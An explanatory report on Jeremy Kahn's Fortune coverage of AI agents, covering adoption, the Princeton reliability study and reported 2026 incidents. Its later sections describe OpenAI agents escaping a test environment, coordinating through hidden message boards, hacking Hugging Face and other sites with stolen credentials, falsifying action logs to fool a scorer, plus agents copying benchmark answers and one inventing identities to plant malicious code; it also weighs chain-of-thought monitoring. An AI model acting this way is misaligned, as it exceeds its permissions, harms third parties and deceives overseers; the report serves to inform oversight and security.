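# Jeremy Kahn's writing on AI agents and the risks of autonomous systems

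## What Kahn says AI agents are and what the labs are selling

Jeremy Kahn is the AI editor of Fortune, the American business magazine, and the lead author of its newsletter Eye on AI. Much of his recent work concerns AI agents, which are systems built around a generative AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT. They complete tasks by using other software instead of only producing text. According to Fortune, Kahn wrote *Mastering AI: A Survival Guide to Our Superpowered Future* (July 2024) and spent eight years at Bloomberg before rejoining the magazine in 2019. He also co-chairs Fortune's Brainstorm AI conferences, according to SXSW London. Fortune describes Eye on AI as a newsletter about how AI is shaping business, which explains why so much of Kahn's advice is for companies.

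Other people also write Eye on AI. In a September edition about agents, Goldman (2025) recalled an earlier one by Sage Lazzaro in which some customers said that agents did not live up to the hype. Kahn also shares bylines on news stories, such as Fortune's report of 24 September 2026 on further hacking by OpenAI's agents, which he wrote with Beatrice Nolan. These stories are evidence of what Fortune reported, but only the pieces Kahn signed alone are evidence of what he thinks, and even in those many of the opinions belong to the executives he interviewed.

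### The April 2025 feature

Kahn gave his fullest early account of AI agents in *AI agents are here*, in the magazine's April/May 2025 issue. He began by noting that nobody agrees on what an AI agent is, "which is convenient if you want to claim to be selling one." His own working definition is a system with a generative model at its core that can complete tasks using other software tools. In his example, a generative model can suggest a holiday itinerary, while an agent can also make the bookings, which takes several steps, use of the internet and a good deal of reasoning.

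In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had defined agents as systems that "can do work for you independently," according to *Introducing Operator* (Willison, 2025). This definition requires independence, whereas Kahn's depends on access to tools and so includes closely supervised systems. Much of what companies were selling in early 2025 would not have met Altman's definition. Craig Le Clair, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, similarly told Kahn that many products were "agent-ish" but few could change their approach to a task as conditions changed.

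Businesses had heard similar promises in the previous decade, when they bought "robotic process automation", software that follows a fixed script to do repetitive work such as copying entries from one database into another. Those systems usually handled one narrow task and failed when they met an exception. Agents are supposed to handle the exceptions. Kahn's source for that claim was Amit Zavery, president of the business software company ServiceNow, which Kahn noted was betting heavily on agents.

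An AI's ability to act also makes its mistakes more serious. An agent that books a bad itinerary spends the user's money, whereas a chatbot that suggests one wastes only a few minutes. Kahn wrote that big companies were cautious because agents could make mistakes when managing critical databases or carrying out financial transactions. Adoption was still early, and companies mainly used agents for customer service and internal IT requests. Ruchir Puri, chief scientist at IBM Research, told him that agents could not yet fully automate writing and debugging software.

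The feature gives figures for two cases. In one, the consulting firm McKinsey used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a pilot agent that watches an inbox for project proposals from potential clients. When one arrives, the agent estimates the staff, time and budget the job needs and suggests which available consultants should do it. A person checks the result. Kahn reported that the average time to scope a project fell from 20 days to two. That is presumably elapsed time, so the consultants' workload may not have fallen as much. The previous autumn, Microsoft had publicised a McKinsey agent for taking on new clients, quite possibly a related project. Microsoft cited a much smaller saving for that agent, a 30% cut in administrative work, according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft Strikes Back at Salesforce, Announces New AI Agents*.

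The other case is about jobs. Le Clair told Kahn of an insurance company in the Netherlands that had 15 contractors in Bulgaria sorting emails about claims. They decided whether each email concerned a new or existing claim, and made sure the details and attachments reached the right databases. Agents took over the work and the company dismissed all 15. Kahn heard this second-hand and did not name the company, and the work was narrow and already outsourced. He thought such cases might be the exception for now. He cited a study by two senior advisers at the Bank for International Settlements, who found that agents did narrow tasks well but lacked "the self-awareness to know when they have gone wrong."

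### From the first products to a slow first year

These products were only a few months old. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is one of the "frontier labs" that build the most capable models. In October 2024, it demonstrated a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer. At about the same time, the business software company Salesforce released its Agentforce agents for general sale, and Microsoft added ten ready-made agents for functions like sales and finance, as Tech Brew (2024) reported. Google released agents in Gemini 2.0 on a limited basis before the end of the year, according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025).

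OpenAI came last with *Introducing Operator* (2025), which presented an agent that used its own web browser to look at pages, type, click and scroll. Its first users were American subscribers to a $200-a-month plan. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) pointed out that every task in the demonstrations, such as buying concert tickets or ordering groceries, was already easy to do without an agent. By July, OpenAI had made Operator part of ChatGPT.

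Kahn's signed pieces from those weeks deal with the market for the products. On 28 January 2025 he wrote in Fortune that agents were one of the subjects dominating talk at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and on 3 February he profiled a startup whose founders thought they could beat Salesforce and Microsoft at agents. A year later, Kahn (2026) recalled that the Chinese company DeepSeek had dampened the hype about agents at that forum when it released its R1 model during the conference.

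In October 2025, Kahn could check the promises against sales. He reported in *Salesforce revamps Agentforce to try to pull customers across the gap* (Kahn, 2025) that about 12,500 companies had adopted Agentforce in its first year, not counting agents in the messaging program Slack. That was just over 8% of Salesforce's customers. Only 6,000 of the deployments were paid, so roughly 4% of customers were paying. Salesforce called it the fastest adoption of any of its products. The exhibits at the company's conference left Kahn with mixed feelings. He found a recipe agent from the retailer Williams-Sonoma gimmicky, but was more impressed by the computer maker Dell, which had cut the time needed to add a new supplier from months to days.

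Customers wanted back some of the rigidity of robotic process automation, and Salesforce's remedy provides it. One of the new tools, Agent Script, lets a business set fixed rules for part of a process and leave the rest to the language model's less predictable reasoning. Adam Evans, who runs AI at Salesforce, told Kahn that the hard part was to create agents that "do things consistently." Kahn concluded that adoption by businesses would "probably run behind over-hyped market expectations." The same newsletter reported that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought current agents "just don't work."

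### Agents that finish the job

The next test was shopping, which is similar to the holiday example. In January 2026 Google let users buy products directly from its Gemini chatbot and the AI mode of its search engine, with Walmart among the first retailers to take part. *As 'agentic commerce' gains ground* (Kahn, 2026) focuses more on what happens before a purchase. Kahn's source was Tim de Rosen, whose company AIVO Standard sells tools for tracking what AI models say about brands. De Rosen found that models described products fairly consistently but made errors about a company's finances, governance and security certifications, which matter in large purchasing decisions. Kahn wrote that most companies keep no record of the prompt, the answer and how the answer fed into a decision, and that regulators in finance or health care will ask for all of these.

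Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reported from a Fortune panel that by June customers still could not easily have an agent complete a purchase. Security checks got in the way, there were no common standards, and some retailers blocked outside agents. OpenAI had moved away from Instant Checkout, its tool for buying inside ChatGPT. Walmart and other early partners then pulled out, according to a panellist who runs a rival shopping service. In his earlier feature article, Kahn had used the step from suggesting to booking to explain what an agent is, and more than a year later that step was still difficult in ordinary retail.

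Agents advanced faster in office work and programming. In *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, Kahn (2026) described OpenAI's plan to turn Codex, its coding agent, into a general agent for business. Codex's weekly users had more than tripled since early February. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, told Kahn that an agent consists of a model and a "harness", which Kahn explained as the surrounding systems that control how the model uses tools, what it remembers and which guardrails apply. Very little of this is specific to code, and an agent that can write programs can also use them to run other software, for example to build a financial model from scattered documents.

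Sottiaux said OpenAI first had to "sandbox it properly", meaning confine the agent so that its mistakes could not spread. Kahn explained that this was necessary because users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, had reported deleted email accounts, as well as data breaches after outsiders fed their agents malicious instructions. The growth continued anyway, and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put weekly users above 5 million in June, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers.

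Five days after the Codex story, Kahn (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI*, reported on a product meant to complete a whole job from one request. Asked to prepare for a customer meeting, Copilot Cowork would assemble the presentation, pull together the financial figures, email the team and schedule preparation time. Jared Spataro, a Microsoft marketing chief, called the change "going from assistance to real doing." Microsoft was also selling Agent 365, at $15 per user per month, which lets IT and security staff monitor and govern a company's agents. Microsoft said it could already see more than 500,000 agents inside its own business.

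In June, Microsoft claimed in *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) that over half of the Fortune 500 were using the product. That is far higher than Agentforce's 8%, but the figures are hard to compare. Microsoft chose the measure, which counts a company as a user whether it has handed over one task or thousands.

### The Karpathy loop and research at OpenAI

Kahn's clearest case of an agent working unattended came from Karpathy, five months after the remark that agents did not work. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, told how Karpathy set a coding agent to improve the training of a small language model and left it running for two days. VentureBeat described the mechanism of the system, which Karpathy named "autoresearch":

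1. The agent reads the training code and proposes a change, for instance to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the model.
2. It edits the code and trains the model for a fixed time, typically five minutes on one graphics chip.
3. It measures how well the model predicts text held back from training.
4. If the score has improved, the change stays. If not, the agent undoes it and tries something else.

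In two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, the 20 changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, tried the system overnight on company data and reported a 19% performance gain after 37 experiments.

Many readers took this for the start of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system keeps improving itself and may escape human control. Kahn explained that the agent was tuning a different, much smaller model and not changing its own training. The code was 630 lines long, a tiny fraction of what a frontier lab works with. He also included critics who said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an established family of methods for automatically searching for better model designs. Karpathy answered that those methods were far weaker because autoresearch used a language model that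 could write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. In June 2025, Kahn had covered a more literal case of self-improvement, a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine that modified its own code, and reported that its makers had caught it trying to cheat (Kahn, 2025).

Karpathy's agent had unusually good conditions for working alone. It could change only one file and had one number to improve, and a failed trial took a few minutes and could be undone. Booking a holiday has none of these advantages. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about work that a computer can score automatically and undo, but much weaker evidence about the office tasks that Microsoft and Salesforce have in mind.

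Karpathy predicted that every frontier lab would do the same at scale. By September 2026, weeks after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI was publishing figures on its agents' research work. Kahn (2026) opened *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* by saying that the agents produced more than three days of research output for each day a human researcher worked. OpenAI made the more modest claim of 3.1 agent-workdays of "effort" per human workday, and effort can go into experiments that fail, as 680 of Karpathy's 700 did.

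Further down, Kahn reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once, and that researchers handed over very little high-level planning. Use also varied widely. The median researcher spent over $600 a day on running agents, while those at the 90th percentile spent over $7,000.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in an essay that the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly was the need to build defences, and he also hoped for voluntary slowdowns. Kahn called this argument for speed circular, because Pachocki offers more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. "Circular" is a little strong, since Pachocki could consistently want better models for defence and still want confidence in safety to set the pace. But Kahn was right that Pachocki did not settle how fast that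 would be.

### The forecast about jobs

The human role shrank over the course of this coverage. In April 2025, a person checked each estimate from McKinsey's agent. By September 2026, OpenAI's researchers were handing over several-hour tasks and stepping in along the way. Puri's judgement about software became outdated soonest, while Kahn's forecast about employment has held up better. He ended the 2025 feature by guessing that most jobs were "probably safe for the next year or two", which runs to about the spring of 2027.

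Kahn stayed sceptical of faster timetables in 2026. In January he reported in Fortune that chief executives at Davos expected job losses to come more slowly than Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did. In February he argued that a viral essay by Matt Shumer on AI's threat to knowledge workers rested on flawed assumptions. In March he wrote in Fortune that AI was not killing off consultants, relying on the strategy chief at Capgemini, a consulting firm that had just signed up to promote OpenAI's agent platform. These are opinions, and several come from people with something to sell. But Eva Roytburg reported in Fortune in May that the job market was healing for everyone "except in the office", though a weak market for office jobs can have causes other than AI.

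None of this contradicts Kahn's forecast, but a forecast about "most jobs" is easy to satisfy. It would still be right if every insurer in Europe dismissed its email contractors.

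## Kahn's reporting on why capable agents are unreliable

A company that replaces staff with agents needs to know that an agent that did a job once will do it again. In *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, Kahn (2026) described his own experience with agents. He often used research agents and found that they worked "pretty well", but newer agents that operate a computer were less dependable. He tried one of these, Computer, from the AI search company Perplexity, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model. It booked him a drop-off slot at his local recycling centre, but when he wanted flight options for a business trip, it worked for 45 minutes, ran up a large bill in tokens (the units of text that models process) and failed.

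The week before, Kahn had attended an Anthropic demonstration in London for people in government and technology policy. He watched Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, struggle at first to sort data in an Excel spreadsheet, then later build a sophisticated budget forecast with no apparent trouble. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made him a text-based business strategy game that looked great, but its rules made no sense.

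These results suggest that how hard a task is for a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. But they came from single attempts at different tasks, so they cannot show whether Computer would have failed at the flights a second time. Kahn turned to a study from Princeton University for evidence from repeated trials.

### How the Princeton study measures reliability

Developers usually judge agents by accuracy, the average share of tasks that a system gets right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this average hides important differences between agents. For example, if two agents each succeed on 80% of tasks but only one fails on the same tasks every time, its users can learn not to give it those tasks, while the other's users can't predict which tasks will fail. To capture such differences, the researchers took four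 dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics. The examples below are the paper's own illustrations, not test results.

| Dimension | What the metrics capture | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (four metrics) | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same actions in the same order and cost the same | An airline's agent approves a refund request three times and denies the identical request twice |
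| Robustness (three) | How far accuracy falls when tools fail, data formats change or users rephrase a request | An agent books the right flight for "Friday morning" and the wrong one for "Friday AM" |
| Predictability, which Kahn calls calibration (three) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for its successes than for its failures | An agent that reviews code is right 55% of the time when it claims 90% confidence |
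| Safety (two) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the harm is when it does | One agent misfiles documents, while another with the same accuracy permanently deletes them |

"Safety" here covers only the damage from ordinary mistakes. It excludes attacks by outsiders and cases where an agent breaks rules to reach a goal.

In the preprint that Kahn read, researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and each has one verifiable answer, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the rest contained errors, so each task counts for almost 4% of the result.

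The researchers ran every task five times, and then again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate faults in the tools. After each task, they had the agent rate its own confidence and used another language model to check whether it had broken any rules. Agents handled crashed servers and slow connections well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to solve a task.

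### Kahn's figures against the paper's

Kahn correctly reported the main finding, that newer models are more reliable but reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. He got some details wrong, though. He wrote that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark and one-seventh as fast on customer service, but he had swapped the two. According to Rabanser and colleagues, reliability on the customer service benchmark, τ-bench, rose by about 0.10 a year on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly half the rate of accuracy. On the general benchmark, GAIA, it rose by only about 0.03 a year. Kahn's mistake made progress look much worse than it was in customer service, one of the main uses companies had found for agents.

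The ratios also depend on how the researchers built their reliability scale. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the least accurate of 15 agents gets 16.7% of tasks right and scores 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate gets 80% right and scores 0.85. Accuracy rises by 63 points between the two, but reliability could have risen by at most 0.31, or 31 points, even if the better agent had been perfectly reliable. The small rise in reliability on GAIA is still a poor result, but the "one-seventh" ratio is a weak measure of how poor.

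Kahn's count of 14 metrics is a smaller error. He may have taken it from the *Methodology* page of Princeton's project website, which includes two extra metrics that do not count towards the scores. He also reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro came top "across the four areas", each with 85% overall. That score averages only three of the areas, leaving out safety because the researchers thought an average would hide rare disasters. An agent could therefore score 85% and still occasionally delete a customer's records.

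Kahn reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the most consistent outcomes, at 73%. That figure came from a faulty formula, which Princeton later corrected after outside readers spotted the error. The researchers had meant to give partial credit when an agent succeeded in, for example, four runs out of five, but the formula gave a task zero unless all five runs had the same result. The 73% was therefore the share of tasks on which Claude succeeded every time or failed every time.

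The corrected score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. On the same runs, Claude's score would have been between 74% and 83%. A high score does not mean an agent is useful, since an agent that always fails also scores 1. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 on this metric.

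Kahn reported two low figures for Gemini 3 Pro without fully explaining them. He wrote that it was poor at judging when its answers were likely to be accurate, "at just 52%". This metric measures how often the agent was more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%, so Gemini's confidence was almost no help in deciding which answers to trust. Kahn had come across this weakness in 2025, when he cited advisers at the Bank for International Settlements who had found that agents could not tell when they had gone wrong.

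Kahn also called Gemini "terrible at avoiding potential catastrophic mistakes, at just 25%". The metric covers only tasks in which the agent has already broken a rule, and it measures how serious the breach was, so the score doesn't mean that Gemini avoids only a quarter of such mistakes. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google gives Gemini 3 Pro a similar score of 0.21 on the original, uncorrected τ-bench, and shows that the model broke no rule in 95% of tasks, so its breaches were serious but uncommon. Even so, a 5% rate would mean 500 breaches a day for a company handling 10,000 daily requests.

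### Why 90% can be enough for an assistant

Kahn endorsed the researchers' distinction between agents that help a person and agents that replace one. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. With an assistant, someone reads the draft or the code before it takes effect, so a bad suggestion wastes only a little time. McKinsey's agent for scoping projects worked this way. An unattended agent sends a refund or changes a database without anyone checking first.

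Whether an agent's failures are predictable matters as much as how many there are. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day and gets 100 wrong. If the errors all involve tickets bought through travel agencies, the company can send those requests to staff and automate the rest. If the errors could be anywhere, staff have to check all 1,000, and much of the saving disappears. This assumes that staff are good at spotting the agent's mistakes, which is harder to count on when most of its work is right.

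Very high accuracy would solve the problem. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's plain-language account of the study, puts the level needed for high-stakes autonomous work at between 99.9% and 99.999%. At 99.9%, the refund agent would make one mistake a day. This range is the researchers' judgement, and the study does not test it. The study also does not compare agents with the people who do these jobs now, who make mistakes and contradict one another too. That comparison would be more useful than a ranking of models to a company choosing between agents and people.

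### Three medical tools in a chain

Kahn used a medical example to show the harm that unreliability can do. The AI researcher Kwansub Yun and the health consultant Claire Hast looked at three AI tools working together. One analysed mammograms with 90% accuracy, and another turned recordings of doctors' examinations into notes with 85% accuracy. Their output went to a diagnostic tool with a reported accuracy of 97%. Kahn gave the combined "reliability score" as 74% and concluded that "one in four patients might be misdiagnosed".

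He did not say whether anyone had measured the 74% on real patients. It is exactly what multiplication gives:

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.97 = 0.742

The figure is therefore probably a calculation. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the tools' errors are independent, meaning that a patient whose mammogram the first tool misreads is no more likely than anyone else to have a faulty note. All three tools would be right for 85% of patients if their errors overlapped as much as possible, and for 72% if no patient had more than one error.

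In going from there to misdiagnosis, Kahn also assumes that every error spoils the diagnosis. Many would not, since a note can contain a wrong word unrelated to the disease. The 85% may well be a share of words rather than patients. The diagnostic tool's 97% might also come from tests on imperfect notes, in which case the multiplication counts some errors twice. "One in four" is a fair warning about connecting tools that nobody has tested together, but it is not an estimate of how many patients would be misdiagnosed.

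The example is also about accuracy, whereas the Princeton study is about reliability. But the arithmetic helps explain why long tasks such as Kahn's flight search are difficult. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, completes a 20-step task 82% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure falls to 36%. An agent that notices a failed step can try again, which is another reason it matters that agents are bad at recognising their own mistakes.

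Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, had made the same point about multi-step tasks the previous summer. Marcus (2025) wrote in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* that each step gives an unreliable system another chance to go wrong. He included a passage by Kahn among his evidence and described him as "often enthusiastic about AI", presumably because doubts from an enthusiast are more persuasive.

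Kahn and Marcus draw different conclusions, however. Marcus thinks large language models don't understand what they are doing and imitate the words people use in completing tasks. He doubts these models can ever be the basis for reliable agents, and would combine them with explicit rules and models of the world. In his newsletter, Kahn backs the Princeton researchers' more modest request that developers measure reliability and design for it. The fixed rules in Salesforce's Agent Script are a small step toward Marcus's approach.

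### Whether the gap has narrowed

The most direct evidence since March comes from the Princeton team, which added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models to the final version of its study. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Results also varied widely with the kind of work. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for consistency on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

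The newer GAIA results are sounder than those available to Kahn. While checking the earlier tests, the researchers found that agents had access to a file containing the correct answers and had often gone straight to copies of the answers online. A missing software component had also made agents fail every task that involved an Excel file, and an agent that fails a task every time scores as consistent. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version.

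Rabanser and colleagues had acknowledged that reliability, though improving more slowly than accuracy, was not necessarily improving slowly. If the trend were linear, agents would be fully reliable in about three years, but the researchers did not expect this because they thought going from 90% to 99% would be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. The flat results on GAIA support their caution, although two models are weak evidence of a trend.

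Agents have not become much better at recognising their own mistakes either. Recent models' stated confidence is closer to their average success rate, but Princeton found that their ability to tell successes from failures had stagnated and in some cases worsened. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, gets about 80% of tasks right on both GAIA and the corrected τ-bench. But its score for telling its successes from its failures is only 57% on GAIA and 52% on τ-bench, according to Princeton. Guessing scores 50% on this metric, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 52%.

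The gap Kahn described has therefore not clearly narrowed in these tests, even though the agents have become more accurate. The researchers had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models may be more consistent than the ones he wrote about.

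## Agents that attacked other companies, and how Kahn says to secure them

Kahn's security coverage is about agents that break into computer systems, rather than agents that make mistakes in ordinary work, as in the Princeton tests. Until July 2026, his main concern was people using AI to break in. In April, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI is a drama company* that Anthropic had given a group of technology and security companies early access to Mythos, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, so they could repair critical software before similar models became widely available. Kahn put this ahead of a busy week of OpenAI news because he thought it might matter more in the long run. He described a growing fear of "unprecedented and potentially catastrophic cybersecurity threats".

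On 5 May Kahn presented two short videos for companies in Fortune's sponsored series *The Enterprise Shift*. *Can you trust AI agents?* (2026) offers four rules for deploying agents safely. Its written description mentions unpredictable behaviour and cascading failures but doesn't list the rules. *Is your data safe?* (2026) covers AI-driven attacks on targets such as banks and aviation.

Two months later, agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

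### The attack on Hugging Face

*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 21 July 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking skills on a public benchmark called ExploitGym, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and a more powerful unreleased model.

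In August, three outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, gave a detailed account. OpenAI had given them six days on its premises and limited what they could investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that each ExploitGym task requires an agent to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. In an estimated 30–40% of the programs, that flaw can't be used to get the code, so the agent has no honest way to succeed.

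From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some agents, mostly ones with impossible tasks, found an internal system where they could leave messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most joined on 11 July, within hours after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The agents eventually reached private database records and code.

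Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. The investigators think an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced three days later that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it didn't know whose. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took "an entire week" to realise that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the discovery on 20 July, so the delay was nine days if counted from 11 July.

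OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. Two of its staff told a security conference that the origins of the breach went back to 7 May, according to Fortune (2026). On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the system they were using to communicate. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and replaced the system, then let testing restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were leaving each other messages on the new system.

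### Why the agents did it

According to the first reports, the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. OpenAI gave this explanation on 21 July, and a day later Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) described a plan "intended to steal the answers". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, had expected the same, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026).

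But the agents had already found a way to work out the hidden code for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their records and disqualify them for getting the code by the wrong route. They went to Hugging Face mainly to look for information that would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes.

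Kahn gave the corrected explanation on 1 September, though the first version was more incomplete than wrong. Wijk and colleagues had AI software classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, but also that 89 were interested in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

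Kahn also called the attack "part of an elaborate cover up", which is accurate only in the sense that the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people. An agent that will tamper with its own grading is still a serious problem for a company, which may be relying on the same records to find out what the agent did.

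### The later cases

The cases that emerged in September make it harder to attribute the Hugging Face attack to the unusual conditions behind it. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack software, removed their safeguards and given many of them impossible tasks.

Early that month, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that agents had used the site as a message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Two days later, Nolan (2026) covered further cases in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. OpenAI then began publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework, starting with six, according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.

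On 24 September, Kahn and Nolan (2026) reported in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, had found attacks by OpenAI's agents on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the crime statistics body of New South Wales, the American data platform Data USA and a digital library at the University of New Mexico. Transluce could link the attacks on the health institute and Data USA directly to the swarm that had attacked Hugging Face.

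The agents in these cases were doing ordinary data retrieval and turned to hacking when they couldn't find the information on an organisation's public pages. Data retrieval is much closer than a hacking test to what businesses ask agents to do. However, the agents were OpenAI's own, and the findings don't show that a customer's agent would behave the same way.

Transluce found strong evidence of similar activity as early as March, and weaker evidence from November 2025. It also found activity until at least 16 September, including failed attempts to break into a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI had announced stricter controls on 18 August, so those controls either had gaps or did not cover the agents involved. Kahn and Nolan suggested that OpenAI might not have known how far the activity extended.

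Other disclosures make that plausible. The Australian government said that in June OpenAI's agents had hacked an agency holding data from Medicare, the national health scheme, and that OpenAI had told it only on 10 September. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

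### Kahn's case against monitoring written reasoning

OpenAI said it would guard against another such attack partly with chain-of-thought monitoring, in which AI models check the reasoning other models write out as they work. In his 1 September newsletter, Kahn argued that this "may not be a particularly effective defense". He relied on a post by Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist and one of the outside investigators. Greenblatt wrote that the logs were so large and complicated that the team had to use AI models to analyse them, and that the models' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to follow. Kahn reasoned that if AI could not make sense of the agents' logs afterwards, companies shouldn't count on it to keep agents under control.

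The investigators' report supports the premise. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and estimate that they spent around $400,000 in computing credits. The analysis ran to more than a thousand pages and contained errors that the team took some time to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Because it had taken part in the attack, the investigators couldn't rule out that it was misleading them.

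But Kahn's conclusion doesn't follow from this. The investigators were trying to reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done over several days, and why. Live monitoring is easier because it only has to detect that something is wrong and alert a person, who can stop the agents and work out the details later. The investigation didn't test live monitoring, since the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside its scope.

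With this many attackers, even a poor monitor might have been enough to find one. Suppose, using invented rates, that it had flagged one in ten of the 700 attackers and wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 other agents. Of its 270 alerts, 70 would have been real, and a person who checked ten at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding an attacker. But a monitor that misclassifies one agent might well misclassify hundreds of near-identical ones. And if a company had only one misbehaving agent, the same monitor would miss it nine times out of ten.

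The agents' reasoning contained plenty for a monitor to notice. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One reasoned that it should continue anyway because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The agents did little to disguise this reasoning but worked hard to falsify the records of their actions. At least 96 of the transcripts contain false entries, although all those the investigators found were small and obvious tests. For this attack, the written reasoning may have been more trustworthy than the action logs.

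Kahn's other argument is stronger. Greenblatt pointed out that these agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language. Future models might not, which would leave a monitor much less to read, whether it worked live or afterwards. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) includes a related warning that agents seem to be getting harder to oversee faster than AI is getting better at helping with oversight. These are reasons not to depend on chain-of-thought monitoring for long, but it could still be useful now.

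### Agents as possible rogue employees

Kahn preferred to treat agents much like employees who might turn against the company, an approach he attributed to cybersecurity experts. Companies would limit what each agent can reach and do, enforce those limits with access controls, and watch the network in real time for suspicious activity. "We don't depend on being able to read employees' minds", he wrote, and he thought companies shouldn't depend on reading agents' minds either.

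Access control is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on knowing why an agent misbehaves. A company could let its refund agent see only the booking in question and pay out no more than a fixed sum. That would limit the damage whether the agent misunderstood a request, followed a hacker's instructions or cheated. Sridhar Iyer of the network security company Versa similarly said in Kahn and Forlini's July article that controls "must remain external to the model". Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs the identity company Trua, told them that stolen passwords and access keys can often be reused. OpenAI's agents had used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, so credentials that expire after each task would be a sensible part of Kahn's approach.

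Some evidence also supports network monitoring. The first sign of trouble at OpenAI in July was the outage that the agents' traffic caused. In another case, an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, inventing human identities to get it approved. The agent's use of an anonymity network to get around restrictions first alerted the institute, according to Techdirt.

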